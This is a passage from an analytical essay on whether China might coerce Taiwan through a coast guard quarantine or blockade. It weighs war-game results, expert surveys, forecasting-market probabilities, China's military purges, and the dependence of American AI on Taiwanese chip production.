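According to the transcript of the CSIS war games launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities said it would be hard to build a coalition against a blockade. She argued that other countries can see why a Chinese conquest of Taiwan would threaten them, but that rerouting their ships is a nuisance by comparison. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, added that Beijing would have more flexibility if it called the operation a quarantine.

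Montgomery and Yoshihara expect China to make the decision even harder. Chinese agents might bribe, blackmail or kill Taiwanese leaders, making Americans wonder whether anyone in Taipei was still in charge. Beijing could also move its nuclear missiles out of their bases, a signal that Tokyo would notice immediately. Montgomery and Yoshihara cite American government reports that China is developing accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which would make a limited nuclear threat easier to believe. Japan might then refuse to let American forces use its bases, and they would struggle to do much without them.

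Montgomery and Yoshihara admit that blockades, assassinations and vague nuclear threats each have a mixed record, but argue that combining them would be more effective. This seems doubtful for a quarantine. China's strongest argument for other countries to stay out is that its coast guard is only checking paperwork, and nobody would believe that while nuclear missiles were leaving their garrisons. Montgomery and Yoshihara also point out that American indifference to Korea ended overnight when the North invaded in June 1950. The combination fits a full blockade better, because Beijing would already have given up on looking harmless.

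A delayed US response would also do less damage than one might expect. Cancian and his colleagues think that direct military action could wait a week or two while the United States assembled a coalition. Taiwan would have most of its electricity for about eight weeks even with no deliveries at all, and all of it under a quarantine that let fuel through. The danger under such a quarantine is that companies and governments would get used to the new rules and, by the third month, see an American escort, rather than the quarantine, as the disruption.

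Washington could act without fighting by sending escorts or supplies and leaving Beijing to decide whether to attack them. In the games, ordinary ships unload in Japan, and ships under Taiwanese or American control carry the cargo through Japanese waters to Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island, then cross the remaining 70 miles or so to Taiwan. This plan needs Japan's consent, which Montgomery and Yoshihara expect China to target.

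An airlift like the one that supplied West Berlin in 1948 and 1949 could bring Taiwan only the bare minimum of supplies. Taiwan has about eight times as many people as Berlin had then. Cancian's team puts the minimum at about 43,000 tons, or 860 flights, a day, which would take nearly all of America's large military transport planes. Electricity might still fall to a fifth of normal, because planes cannot carry natural gas in useful amounts. An airlift could allow time for talks if China chose not to shoot at the planes.

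Sanctions would take longer. Rhodium Group's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, written with the Atlantic Council think tank, examines what the G7 group of rich democracies could do in a crisis short of war and identifies coordination as one of the main difficulties. The costs would fall unevenly, and a country that exports a lot to China would be slow to join sanctions over a week of inspections. American tariffs have become so common that another one may not sway Beijing. The threat of sanctions would be stronger if governments agreed in advance what would trigger them, such as the first seizure of a foreign ship.

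Alperovitch proposes a much bigger threat, that Washington should warn Beijing now that a blockade would lead it to recognize Taiwan as independent. This would give China a strong reason not to start one, since preventing independence is one of its main aims. But if China went ahead anyway, carrying out the threat might provoke the invasion it was supposed to prevent. Few presidents would overturn 50 years of policy over two searches off Kaohsiung, so China would also have trouble believing the threat applied to a limited quarantine.

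### Pressure on Taipei

Alperovitch's strongest argument concerns whether Taiwan would surrender. He finds no modern case of a country or even a city surrendering purely because of economic devastation. Leningrad held out against the German siege for about two and a half years while huge numbers of its people starved, and Sarajevo endured nearly four years of siege in the 1990s. He also cites polling in which only 1.2% of Taiwanese wanted unification as soon as possible and 7% wanted it at all.

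The word "purely" greatly narrows that claim. Blockades have often helped to defeat countries that were also losing on land, as the Confederacy and imperial Germany were. People in Leningrad had good reason to think that surrender would be worse than hunger, whereas Beijing would try to make giving in look painless, especially at first. Taiwan's politicians already disagree about how to deal with China, and the opposition, which controls the legislature, has resisted larger defense budgets.

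Still, these sieges are better evidence about surrender than about smaller concessions. A government that would never accept rule from Beijing might agree to delay an arms purchase or quietly let shippers file Chinese forms. But in 2014, students occupied Taiwan's legislature over a trade agreement with China, and the backlash helped bring the present ruling party to power. A president who conceded something under visible Chinese pressure would face at least as much anger.

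Disrupting Taiwan's energy supply is the most likely way for China to raise the pressure without a blockade. In the summer of 2025, the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) and a Taiwanese university center ran an exercise called "Energy Siege", which began with cyberattacks and administrative measures that quietly turned into a "shadow" quarantine of Taiwan's energy imports. Larger fuel stocks would help even more against this kind of pressure than against a full blockade, because late tankers matter much less when storage tanks are full. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) also presents energy resilience as a way to withstand a quarantine.

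Beijing can keep up a quarantine for months with little harm to itself if it lets food, fuel and chips through, but most Taiwanese will hardly notice and their government will have little reason to concede. Cutting off fuel would put real pressure on Taiwan, but it would also cause a chip shortage that hurts China and gives other countries a reason to intervene. China might do best with moderate pressure that it could tighten at any time. Taipei would then be responding to the threat of further harm, which is how Schelling thought coercion should work.

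### If it is so promising, why has China not tried it?

Alperovitch takes the fact that China has not blockaded Taiwan as a sign that Chinese leaders also expect a blockade to fail. By the same reasoning, they must expect an invasion to fail, since China has not invaded either, yet he considers invasion the real threat. China's coast guard and nuclear forces are also much stronger than they were ten years ago, so its past restraint is a poor guide to what it will do now. The patrols of 2026, which began two years after he wrote, suggest that Beijing is at least testing a quarantine.

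His argument applies best to an operation meant to strangle Taiwan's economy. He says selective customs control "suffers from the same problems", but China avoids most of the economic harm if trade continues. The risk of fighting is also lower, though a collision could quickly change that. Failure doesn't have to be humiliating, either. In CSIS's limited scenario, China withdraws most of its ships after a week and can say that it has finished its inspections.

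Alperovitch thinks a blockade would make sense only if China had already mobilized for an invasion and could threaten one if anybody interfered. Montgomery and Yoshihara also want the invasion threat "lurking in the background" of their scenario. But it is hard to combine this threat with a quarantine, because months of visible mobilization would give away the surprise that makes a quarantine attractive. The Cancian team adds that a blockade is a bad opening for an invasion, because it puts other countries on alert and China may lose ships it would need for the landing.

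### What China would count as success

Whether a quarantine would work depends heavily on what Beijing wants from it.

| Aim | Who has to give way | Chance of success with a quarantine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Show that China can regulate traffic to Taiwan | Shipping companies | Good |
| Punish Taipei for a speech, visit or arms purchase | Nobody | Good, but the effect may not last |
| Keep American weapons out | The United States | Poor if Washington escorts the shipments |
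| Win a change in Taiwanese policy | Taiwan's government | Uncertain, better for small and quiet concessions |
| Force unification | Taiwan's government and voters | Very poor |

These are rough judgments. The war games cannot settle them, since they measure ships, electricity and deaths and leave the politics to the reader.

The modest aims are the easiest because China can achieve them without Taipei's agreement. If most ships filed declarations for a week, Beijing would have its precedent even if Taiwan's president denounced it. Kavanagh and Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment have argued that steady pressure of this kind could subdue Taiwan "in the ways that matter" without formal unification. Alperovitch replies that Xi says he wants formal unification. Both can be right, because a leader may settle for control over Taiwan's choices for a decade while still demanding formal unification.

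A precedent could also fade once Chinese ships left, because companies would have little reason to keep filing and Taipei could penalize any that did. Beijing would have to repeat the operation or keep ships nearby to keep the rule in force. Each repetition would take less effort if companies had obeyed the time before. It would also give Taiwan another few months to buy fuel, requisition ships and practice escorts.

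## How likely each measure is compared with invasion

For years, specialists on Taiwan have generally thought China is more likely to quarantine or blockade the island than to invade it. How much more likely is less certain, because it depends a lot on what Beijing wants and on how forecasters count a blockade that turns into an invasion.

### The CSIS survey of 2022

CSIS polled 64 specialists in August and September 2022, just after China's live-fire drills around Taiwan. Twenty-eight were former senior US officials, 23 had been government policy or intelligence analysts, and 13 worked at universities and think tanks. They rated how likely several events were over the next ten years.

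| Event within ten years | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibious invasion of Taiwan | 2% | 8% | 63% | 27% |
| Deliberate escalation of force short of invasion | 22% | 30% | 44% | 5% |
| Accident or collision between militaries | 22% | 34% | 39% | 5% |

The 2% in the first row is a single respondent. Fewer than one in ten respondents thought China would probably invade, while 52% thought it would probably use force short of invasion. CSIS gave a blockade as its example of such force. The 52% doesn't show how many expected a quarantine, because the phrase also covers missile strikes or the capture of an outlying island, and it may not cover a coast guard quarantine, which Beijing would call policing.

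The 52% is the share of respondents who picked certain words, not the probability of an event, and CSIS attached no percentages to those words. The biggest problem is "possible", the most common answer on invasion, which could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

If "very likely" means 90%, "likely" 70%, "possible" 15% and "unlikely" 10%, the average respondent puts the chance of invasion at about 19% and of lesser force at about 48%. If "possible" means 40% instead, the averages are about 35% and 58%. Respondents rate lesser force as more likely in both cases, but by roughly two to one rather than the six to one in the headline figures.

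Former senior officials were less worried than the other respondents. None of them thought an invasion likely, and only 11% thought force short of invasion very likely, compared with 31% of the others. They may know more about how governments decide whether to use force, or they may just be used to guarded language.

The low rating for invasion also depends on what Taiwan does. More than three quarters of respondents expected China to invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence. Otherwise most saw China as fairly patient. About 84% thought it would wait for unification but would not accept the present situation forever, and 83% thought it had no plan to use significant force by 2027.

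### How the answers depend on Beijing's aim

In a survey from late 2023, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts to rate China's options over the next five years, both if Beijing wanted to punish and coerce Taiwan and if it wanted to force unification immediately. The table gives the share of American and then Taiwanese experts who called each action likely or very likely.

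| Action | If Beijing wants to punish Taiwan | If Beijing wants immediate unification |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of the main island | Just under half / 71% | A quarantine came last |
| Quarantine of outlying islands | 65% / 66% | A quarantine came last |
| Less violent "distant" blockade | 23% / 51% | 73% / 77% |
| Blockade with heavy use of weapons | Three times as high among Taiwanese as among Americans | About 80% / about 80% |
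| Invasion | A small minority of each group | Slightly under 77% / 77% |

Experts considered a quarantine China's most likely choice for punishing Taiwan but its least likely choice for forcing unification. The American experts, however, mainly expected a quarantine of outlying islands such as Kinmen and Matsu, and a slim majority doubted that China would quarantine the main island even to punish Taiwan. The difference matters for chips because the fabs and the main airport are on the main island.

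The experts did not estimate how likely Beijing was to adopt either aim, so the two columns cannot be combined into a single ranking. Most Taiwanese respondents expected an invasion if Beijing wanted immediate unification, but the overall risk of invasion could still be low. For example, if there is a 10% chance that Beijing tries to force unification within five years, and it would invade in half of those cases, the chance of an invasion for that reason is 5%.

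The two groups also disagreed about where a quarantine would lead. Among the Americans, 58% thought Beijing would choose one to increase pressure without starting a fight, and about a third saw it as a step toward an imminent blockade or invasion. Only 26% of the Taiwanese thought Beijing would be trying to avoid a fight. Nearly half of them saw a quarantine as a flexible option that could put pressure on Taiwan and also prepare for something worse, so in their view it could come before an invasion rather than replace one.

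The two surveys provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because many of the same people answered both. Of the 47 American respondents who let CSIS publish their names in 2023, 31 had also taken part in 2022, including Bonny Lin, who led both surveys.

Quiggin suspects that analysts, CSIS in particular, have started promoting the quarantine threat because an invasion would almost certainly fail and a blockade would expose Chinese ships to attack. The survey respondents may have reasoned similarly. But if Quiggin is right about invasions and blockades, planners in Beijing have the same reason to consider quarantines.

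### Capability and American intervention

A quarantine is also much easier to carry out. In 2023, about 90% of the American experts and 62% of the Taiwanese ones agreed that China could already impose a quarantine that substantially reduced trade into Taiwan. The figures were 80% and 60% for a blockade, and 27% and 17% for an invasion. The quarantine question was about imports, so the answers are weak evidence on whether China could control chip exports by air.

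Even if China could blockade Taiwan, about 60% of the Americans and 69% of the Taiwanese thought a blockade alone could not force unification. Roughly a third of each group thought it might if China could also credibly threaten an invasion. Only three Americans and no Taiwanese thought a blockade with maximum pressure would be enough by itself.

In the same survey, experts were also much more confident that US forces would intervene against an invasion than against a quarantine. The Taipei Times reported that 96% of the American experts and 72% of the Taiwanese experts were at least moderately confident that the US would intervene against an invasion. For a quarantine, 63% of the Americans and 40% of the Taiwanese expressed some confidence in US intervention, and only 29% and 15% were at least moderately confident that American allies would join in.

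Beijing's expectations matter more than those of these experts. In 2022 every respondent thought Chinese leaders assumed that the United States would send forces if China invaded without provocation. That assumption may have weakened. In December 2025 CSIS polled 79 former US officials and China experts for *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), and 68% agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan's defense than a year earlier.

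In that survey, 41% of respondents also said that the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years had risen, while 24% said it had fallen. These answers show which way respondents thought the risk had moved, but not how large they thought it was. A respondent who thought the chance had risen from 1% to 2% would have given the same answer as one who thought it had risen from 20% to 40%.

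### Other expert forecasts

Experts outside the CSIS surveys rank the measures the same way. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024), a review of forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023, finds that authors who compare a blockade with an invasion always rate invasion as less likely. But few give a probability, and almost none of the scholarly works give a date. No public study uses a statistical model, and von Sydow found no published forecasts from mainland China.

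One survey in the review did collect numerical estimates. In 2023, a research project on international relations asked 354 scholars how likely China was to use force against Taiwan in the next year, and the median answer was 10% to 19%. Only about 6% of respondents expected China to do so, and it did not. One year without an attack does not refute the median estimate, but a 15% chance every year would mean about an 80% chance over ten years, which few of those scholars would probably have defended. People often overestimate small risks when they have to give a number.

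Researchers also ask about invasion much more often than about milder measures. In early 2025 Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities sent a questionnaire to 162 American specialists, and 51 replied. *Expert survey* (Kavanagh, 2025) lists questions about the likelihood of an invasion, how long the war would last and how many Americans would die, but none about a blockade or a quarantine. As a result, there is less evidence about the measures that experts consider more likely.

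### Forecasting sites and betting markets

Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus submit probabilities and build public track records. By mid-November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), and together they gave an invasion a 10% chance before 2028. A group of 90 forecasters gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

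The blockade estimates have risen over time. They were 30% and 50% in Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* at some point before January 2025, and 40% and 60% in Metaculus' 2023 question on a full-scale blockade by early 2025. With a fixed deadline, each month without a blockade should lower the estimate a little, so forecasters must have become more worried. These figures probably leave out most of the milder scenarios, since a limited quarantine would presumably not be "full-scale".

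On Polymarket, a prediction market, contracts pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of seven cents implies a chance of about 7%. At the end of May 2026, prices on Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, implied a 7% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of the year and a 15% chance by the end of 2027. By late July, the price for 2027 was 13 cents, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

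Orrery's *The market moved* reports a prediction-market price for a blockade during 2026, but it is very weak evidence because traders had bet only $537 on that contract, compared with $32 million on the matching invasion contract. The price stood at 9% in late May, which would make a blockade hardly more likely than an invasion.

A contract on whether China would blockade Taiwan by June 30, 2026, attracted about $1.3 million. Its price peaked at 24% in October 2025 and had fallen to 10% by December 30, even though China was holding live-fire drills near Taiwan, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). The price was 1% in late May 2026, and the deadline passed without a blockade.

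Most quarantines would not count under Polymarket's rules. The contract pays only if China uses or threatens force to restrict foreign commercial traffic at Taiwan's main ports or airports. The rules exclude customs delays without physical enforcement, incidents limited to outlying islets, and the inspection or seizure of a single ship that isn't part of a wider pattern. CSIS's limited quarantine, which involves online forms and one or two searches, would probably not qualify. Its full quarantine might qualify if Chinese crews kept turning ships away.

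Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* implied a 32% chance in spring 2026. Manifold users bet play money, and this market is settled by the result of a Metaculus question.

These figures have different deadlines, so they are easier to compare as yearly rates. A 40% chance of a blockade over about four years is roughly 12% a year, because an 88% chance of avoiding one each year gives a 60% chance of avoiding one for four years. The rates in the table are calculated on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

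| Forecast | Event and deadline | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Blockade by the end of 2029 | 40% | 12% |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7% | 12% |
| Polymarket, July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Manifold, spring 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2029 | 32% | 10% |

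Metaculus users rate a blockade a little over twice as likely per year as an invasion. Bettors put the chance of an invasion about twice as high as Metaculus users do, perhaps because markets are bad at pricing unlikely events. A trader who is sure there will be no invasion has to put up 93 cents and wait seven months to earn seven cents, so few people try to push the price down. The yearly rates would also be misleading if the risk is concentrated in particular years, such as those after Taiwan's next presidential election.

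### Blockades that begin an invasion

The figures for blockade and invasion overlap, because China would probably blockade Taiwan while invading it. The analyst Ian Easton, drawing on leaked Chinese military sources, calls a blockade the opening phase of any invasion, and Taiwanese military planners assume the same, according to von Sydow. If a forecaster counts blockades that accompany an invasion, part of the 40% chance of a blockade is the risk of an invasion.

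The chance of a blockade without an invasion is the chance of any blockade minus the chance that both happen. If an invasion before 2030 has a 20% chance and 80% of invasions would include a blockade, the chance of both is 16%. Subtracting that from the 40% Metaculus forecast for any blockade leaves 24% for a blockade alone. On these assumptions, a blockade of any kind is twice as likely as an invasion, but a blockade alone is only slightly more likely than an invasion.

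| Chance of invasion before 2030 | Both | Blockade without invasion | Invasion without blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 32% | 2% |
| 20% | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| 32% (Manifold) | 26% | 14% | 6% |

With Manifold's figure, an invasion is more than twice as likely as a blockade alone. On these assumptions, the two are equally likely when the chance of an invasion is about 22%. The usual claim that a blockade is more likely than an invasion therefore holds only for people who already think an invasion is fairly unlikely. Most experts do, but the claim isn't evidence against someone who doesn't.

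The subtraction removes slightly too much to estimate the chance of coercion, because it also excludes blockades that Beijing intended as pressure but that later escalated into a landing. In 2023, a third of the Taiwanese experts thought a blockade would probably escalate that way. If a quarter of the 16% began like that, the chance that Beijing would try to coerce Taiwan with a blockade would be 28%. Forecasts of a quarantine would need the same kind of correction.

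### What American intelligence agencies expect

In March 2026, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, ODNI (2026), concluded that Beijing did "not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027. American officials have said for years that Xi ordered his military to be able to take Taiwan by that year, and many people have treated it as a deadline for war. The agencies also found no fixed timeline for unification, although Beijing publicly ties it to its goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049. They said Chinese officials recognize that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

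Defense News (2026) pointed out that, a few months earlier, the Pentagon had described 2027 as Beijing's target date for having forces that could win a war over the island. Both statements can be true, since a military can get ready by a certain date even if its government hasn't decided to use it.

The assessment's section on China and Taiwan mentions neither a quarantine nor a blockade. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, notes that the public analysis covers only an invasion. The agencies did expect Beijing to keep working toward unification in 2026 "short of conflict", a phrase that could cover the coast guard patrols that began east of Taiwan that June.

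By October, US officials had become more confident that China would not invade before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on four anonymous sources. Their main reasons were that anti-corruption purges have delayed military preparations and that Beijing wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official suggested that the risk would rise in 2028 if President Lai wins again.

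The military delays matter much less for a quarantine, because coast guard crews can inspect freighters without a landing force. But the coming election is a reason to put off a quarantine too. China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan before the 1996 election, and Lee Teng-hui, the candidate it was trying to weaken, won easily. A quarantine in 2027 could help Lai in the same way. The risk of an invasion before 2028 has therefore probably fallen more than the risk of a quarantine, but both seem lower than they would be without the election.

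### The purge of China's top generals

In January 2026, the Communist Party accused Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, of serious violations of discipline and law. Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, lost his post at the same time. This left only two members on the Central Military Commission, which used to have seven: Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who is also responsible for fighting corruption.

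Hobepappel (2026), writing for an Estonian defense think tank, doubts that two men with so many other duties would launch an attack. The Chinese military also has not yet adopted the joint training it would need for a blockade or an invasion. The next full selection of the commission should come in late 2027, and its new members would need a few more years to carry out their plans.

Hobepappel also considers the opposite explanation, that Xi removed Zhang because the general thought an early attack was not feasible and preferred to prepare for 2035. In that case, the purge removed someone who might have held Xi back. Lack of readiness has not always stopped Beijing from going to war. Mao sent lightly equipped troops against American forces in Korea in 1950, and China fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine. But in both cases, Chinese leaders saw an immediate threat to the country's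 security.

Both explanations could be partly right. The purge probably makes a large attack less likely for the next year or two, while leaving fewer generals who would dare to argue against one later. It should have less effect on the likelihood of a quarantine. The coast guard answers to the same commission, but sending cutters to check paperwork requires far less coordination than landing an army.

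In the December 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues, 57% of experts said the earlier purges had had a major impact but would not prevent China from using significant force in the next two years. Only 13% thought the purges would prevent it. The survey ended a month before Zhang's fall, so the same experts might now be more doubtful that China would use such force.

### Those who still expect an invasion

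A minority of specialists consider an invasion likely. McKinney and Harris (2024) concluded that China would probably invade within ten years, because almost everything that once deterred Beijing had weakened and its leaders now expected to gain less from restraint. In 2023, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, put the chance of an invasion within ten years at more than 50%. Much of the apparent disagreement between his estimate and the 10% on Metaculus arises because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. His estimate works out to about 7% a year, compared with 5% on Metaculus and around 10% on the betting sites.

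China's equipment is the best evidence that an invasion of Taiwan is a serious possibility. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) describes civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles, and gear for bringing troops ashore without a port. China has also hardened dozens of air bases and built up its missile forces. A blockade doesn't require landing ferries, so Beijing wants at least the option of an invasion.

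But preparing for a landing also makes coercion more effective. *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026) reports that Adam Savit of the America First Policy Institute, who thinks an invasion within five years is unlikely, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a main purpose of China's military readiness is to be able to threaten one credibly. The one-third of CSIS's respondents who thought a blockade might force unification said China would need a credible threat of invasion. The ferries are therefore evidence for both invasion and coercion, and they don't show which Beijing prefers.

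Kapper also cites an Axios report that, after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, some of President Trump's advisers saw a greater chance of a Chinese move on Taiwan within five years. Brandon Weichert, a national security commentator, dismissed this and expects China to prefer a blockade, because American operations around Iran and Cuba have given it a pretext. Savit warned that a blockade would need the Chinese navy and could easily lead to fighting, especially near Japanese waters.

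Several former officials criticized the March intelligence assessment in The Washington Times (2026). James Fanell, a retired navy captain and former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, called it "blatantly wrong" and said that China was increasingly likely to use its military. Carl Schuster, also a retired navy captain, worried that Beijing might decide between 2027 and 2030 that the time to act had come. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said that Xi could change his mind overnight and that nobody around him would object. John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst, criticized the assessment's reasoning but suspected that its broad conclusion was right.

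Schriver's warning is the hardest to answer, because intelligence about what Xi "currently" plans cannot rule out a new plan. The same concern applies at least as much to a quarantine, which Beijing could prepare faster and with less notice.

Predictions with specific dates have done badly so far. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, warned in 2021 that an invasion might come within two years, and repeated the warning in 2023. In 2022 the head of the US Navy thought it could happen that year or the next, and an air force general had a "gut" feeling that the United States would be at war with China in 2025. These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but they are weak evidence about the underlying risk. Even if the chance of an invasion were 10% every year, five years without one would be more likely than not.

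### Chip quarantines and export restrictions

None of these surveys, forecasting questions or betting contracts is about a quarantine aimed at chips. The 2023 survey comes closest, but it defined a quarantine by its effect on goods entering Taiwan.

A chip quarantine must be less likely than a quarantine of any kind, probably much less. If there were a 25% chance of a quarantine within five years, and one in ten quarantines targeted chip exports, the chance of a chip quarantine would be 2.5%. Both inputs are guesses, but Beijing seems to have little reason to start with chips, which leave Taiwan by plane and are the cargo most likely to provoke an American response.

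The United States, China and Taiwan already use export restrictions, so the open question is how severe they will become. In the December 2025 survey, just over half of the experts expected Washington and Beijing each to keep only some of their Busan promises. Another 34% thought neither side was likely to keep its commitments.

More than two thirds of the experts also thought China had used its rare-earth leverage well. 52% expected that leverage to last up to five more years, and another 30% expected it to last more than ten. ODNI expects Beijing to keep the United States dependent on China for critical minerals while reducing its own dependence in chips and AI. If Beijing believes its rare-earth controls worked and will keep working for years, it will probably use them again. At Busan, it suspended the widest of those controls for a year, and it has since extended the suspension only to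 January 2027, so this prediction may be tested soon.

Restrictions that stop some factories are already fairly common. In 2025, Chinese measures on magnets and on Nexperia's chips each halted production at car plants. On that record, another such stoppage in any year looks more likely than a blockade, even if the chance of a blockade is the 12% a year that Metaculus implies. A complete cutoff lasting many months would be much rarer. The nearest precedent, China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, lasted eleven months and did not stop all shipments.

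## Whether competition over AI chips makes coercion of Taiwan more likely

Since 2025, several American analysts have argued that AI gives China a new reason to move against Taiwan, because the American lead in AI depends on chips made there. The full argument has five premises, which different people have put forward.

1. *A lead in AI could bring decisive power.* Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. They think some rivals might attack first to prevent it.
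2. *The lead depends on the supply of AI chips.* Hendrycks and his coauthors expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its AI is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also treats total computing power as America's real advantage.
3. *America's supply depends on Taiwan.* Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, write that Taiwan produces virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading models. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called the island "indispensable" to American AI in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).
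4. *Losing that supply would hurt America more than China.* Hendrycks and colleagues say this of an invasion, which they think could hand China a decisive advantage in AI.
5. *China could cut the supply without invading.* Eyck Freymann's quarantine scenario, in which Beijing controls what leaves the island, is one version of this claim.

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The only action against Taiwan they discuss is an invasion, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mostly have military action in mind, so applying their argument to a quarantine takes an extra step.

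Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that a Chinese government that wanted to damage American AI by cutting off Taiwan would have a reason to act soon, because the damage will shrink as TSMC moves production to Arizona.

### How much an AI lead is worth

China's actions depend less on whether the first premise is true than on whether Xi Jinping believes it. American opinion is split. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a dispute over what happens when AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips before AI reaches that point. Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, regards such self-improvement as another step in normal AI development.

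There is much less evidence about Beijing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether China's top leaders expect human-level AI soon, and note that Chinese policy seems to focus more on applying AI in areas such as robotics. They worry that an American breakthrough could quickly change minds in Beijing.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet this roughly sevenfold advantage has given American models a lead of only months, though Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, and American companies accuse them of training on the outputs of American models.

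RAND's argument is more about how much AI models can be used than about how good they are. Chips determine how many customers a model can serve and how many tasks it can do at once. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This is consistent with RAND's argument, although prices and access to foreign customers must explain part of the difference.

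So the second premise is most plausible for gradual economic gains, while the first is about a sudden breakthrough. They support each other less than they seem to, unless automated research turns extra chips into much better models.

### Advanced production outside Taiwan

Bloomberg's economists put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62% in the report that Insurance Journal republished in February 2026. That is well below the usual estimate of 90%, probably because they count more processes as advanced. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. Intel began production on its newest process, 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, but mainly for its own PC and server processors. Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. Neither company does much work for Nvidia's data-center business, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that TSMC makes almost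 every leading AI chip.

The main alternative is therefore TSMC's own site in Arizona. SemiWiki gives this schedule.

| Plant in Arizona | Process | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometer | In production |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Built, mass production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometer | Under construction |
| Fourth fab | Newer processes | Construction due to start |
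| First advanced packaging plant | Packaging | Construction due to start |

TSMC has raised its planned US investment to $265 billion. Its chairman has said that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will eventually be in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, but not the newer Rubin, which needs a 3-nanometer process. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* puts its output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. That is at most about 2% of TSMC's total capacity, which TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists as more than 17 million wafers a year.

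That 2% is less discouraging than it sounds, because AI chips need few wafers. A wafer holds roughly 60 Blackwell-sized pieces of silicon, and each processor uses two, so a wafer might yield 25 working processors after defects. At that rate, Nvidia would need about 20,000 wafers a month to make the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. If TSMC gave Nvidia the Arizona capacity used by Apple, AMD and other customers, it might be able to print the silicon for a large part of Nvidia's output there.

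TSMC's Arizona factory cannot finish AI processors on its own. TSMC shipped its first batch of Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging, according to TrendForce (2025), and the American packaging plant is still years from full production. Intel and Samsung have their own ways of joining a processor to its memory, but Nvidia would have to redesign and test its packages to use them. For the next few years, packaging is probably a more serious weakness than wafer production.

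### China's own AI chips

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of Nvidia's H100 processor from 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output should equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

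China has plenty of wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That is more than Arizona produces, although SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does with the process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's chip output. Of its 1.5 million chips, half use a slower kind of memory, most of the rest use stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's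 through 2028.

The software for Huawei's chips is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

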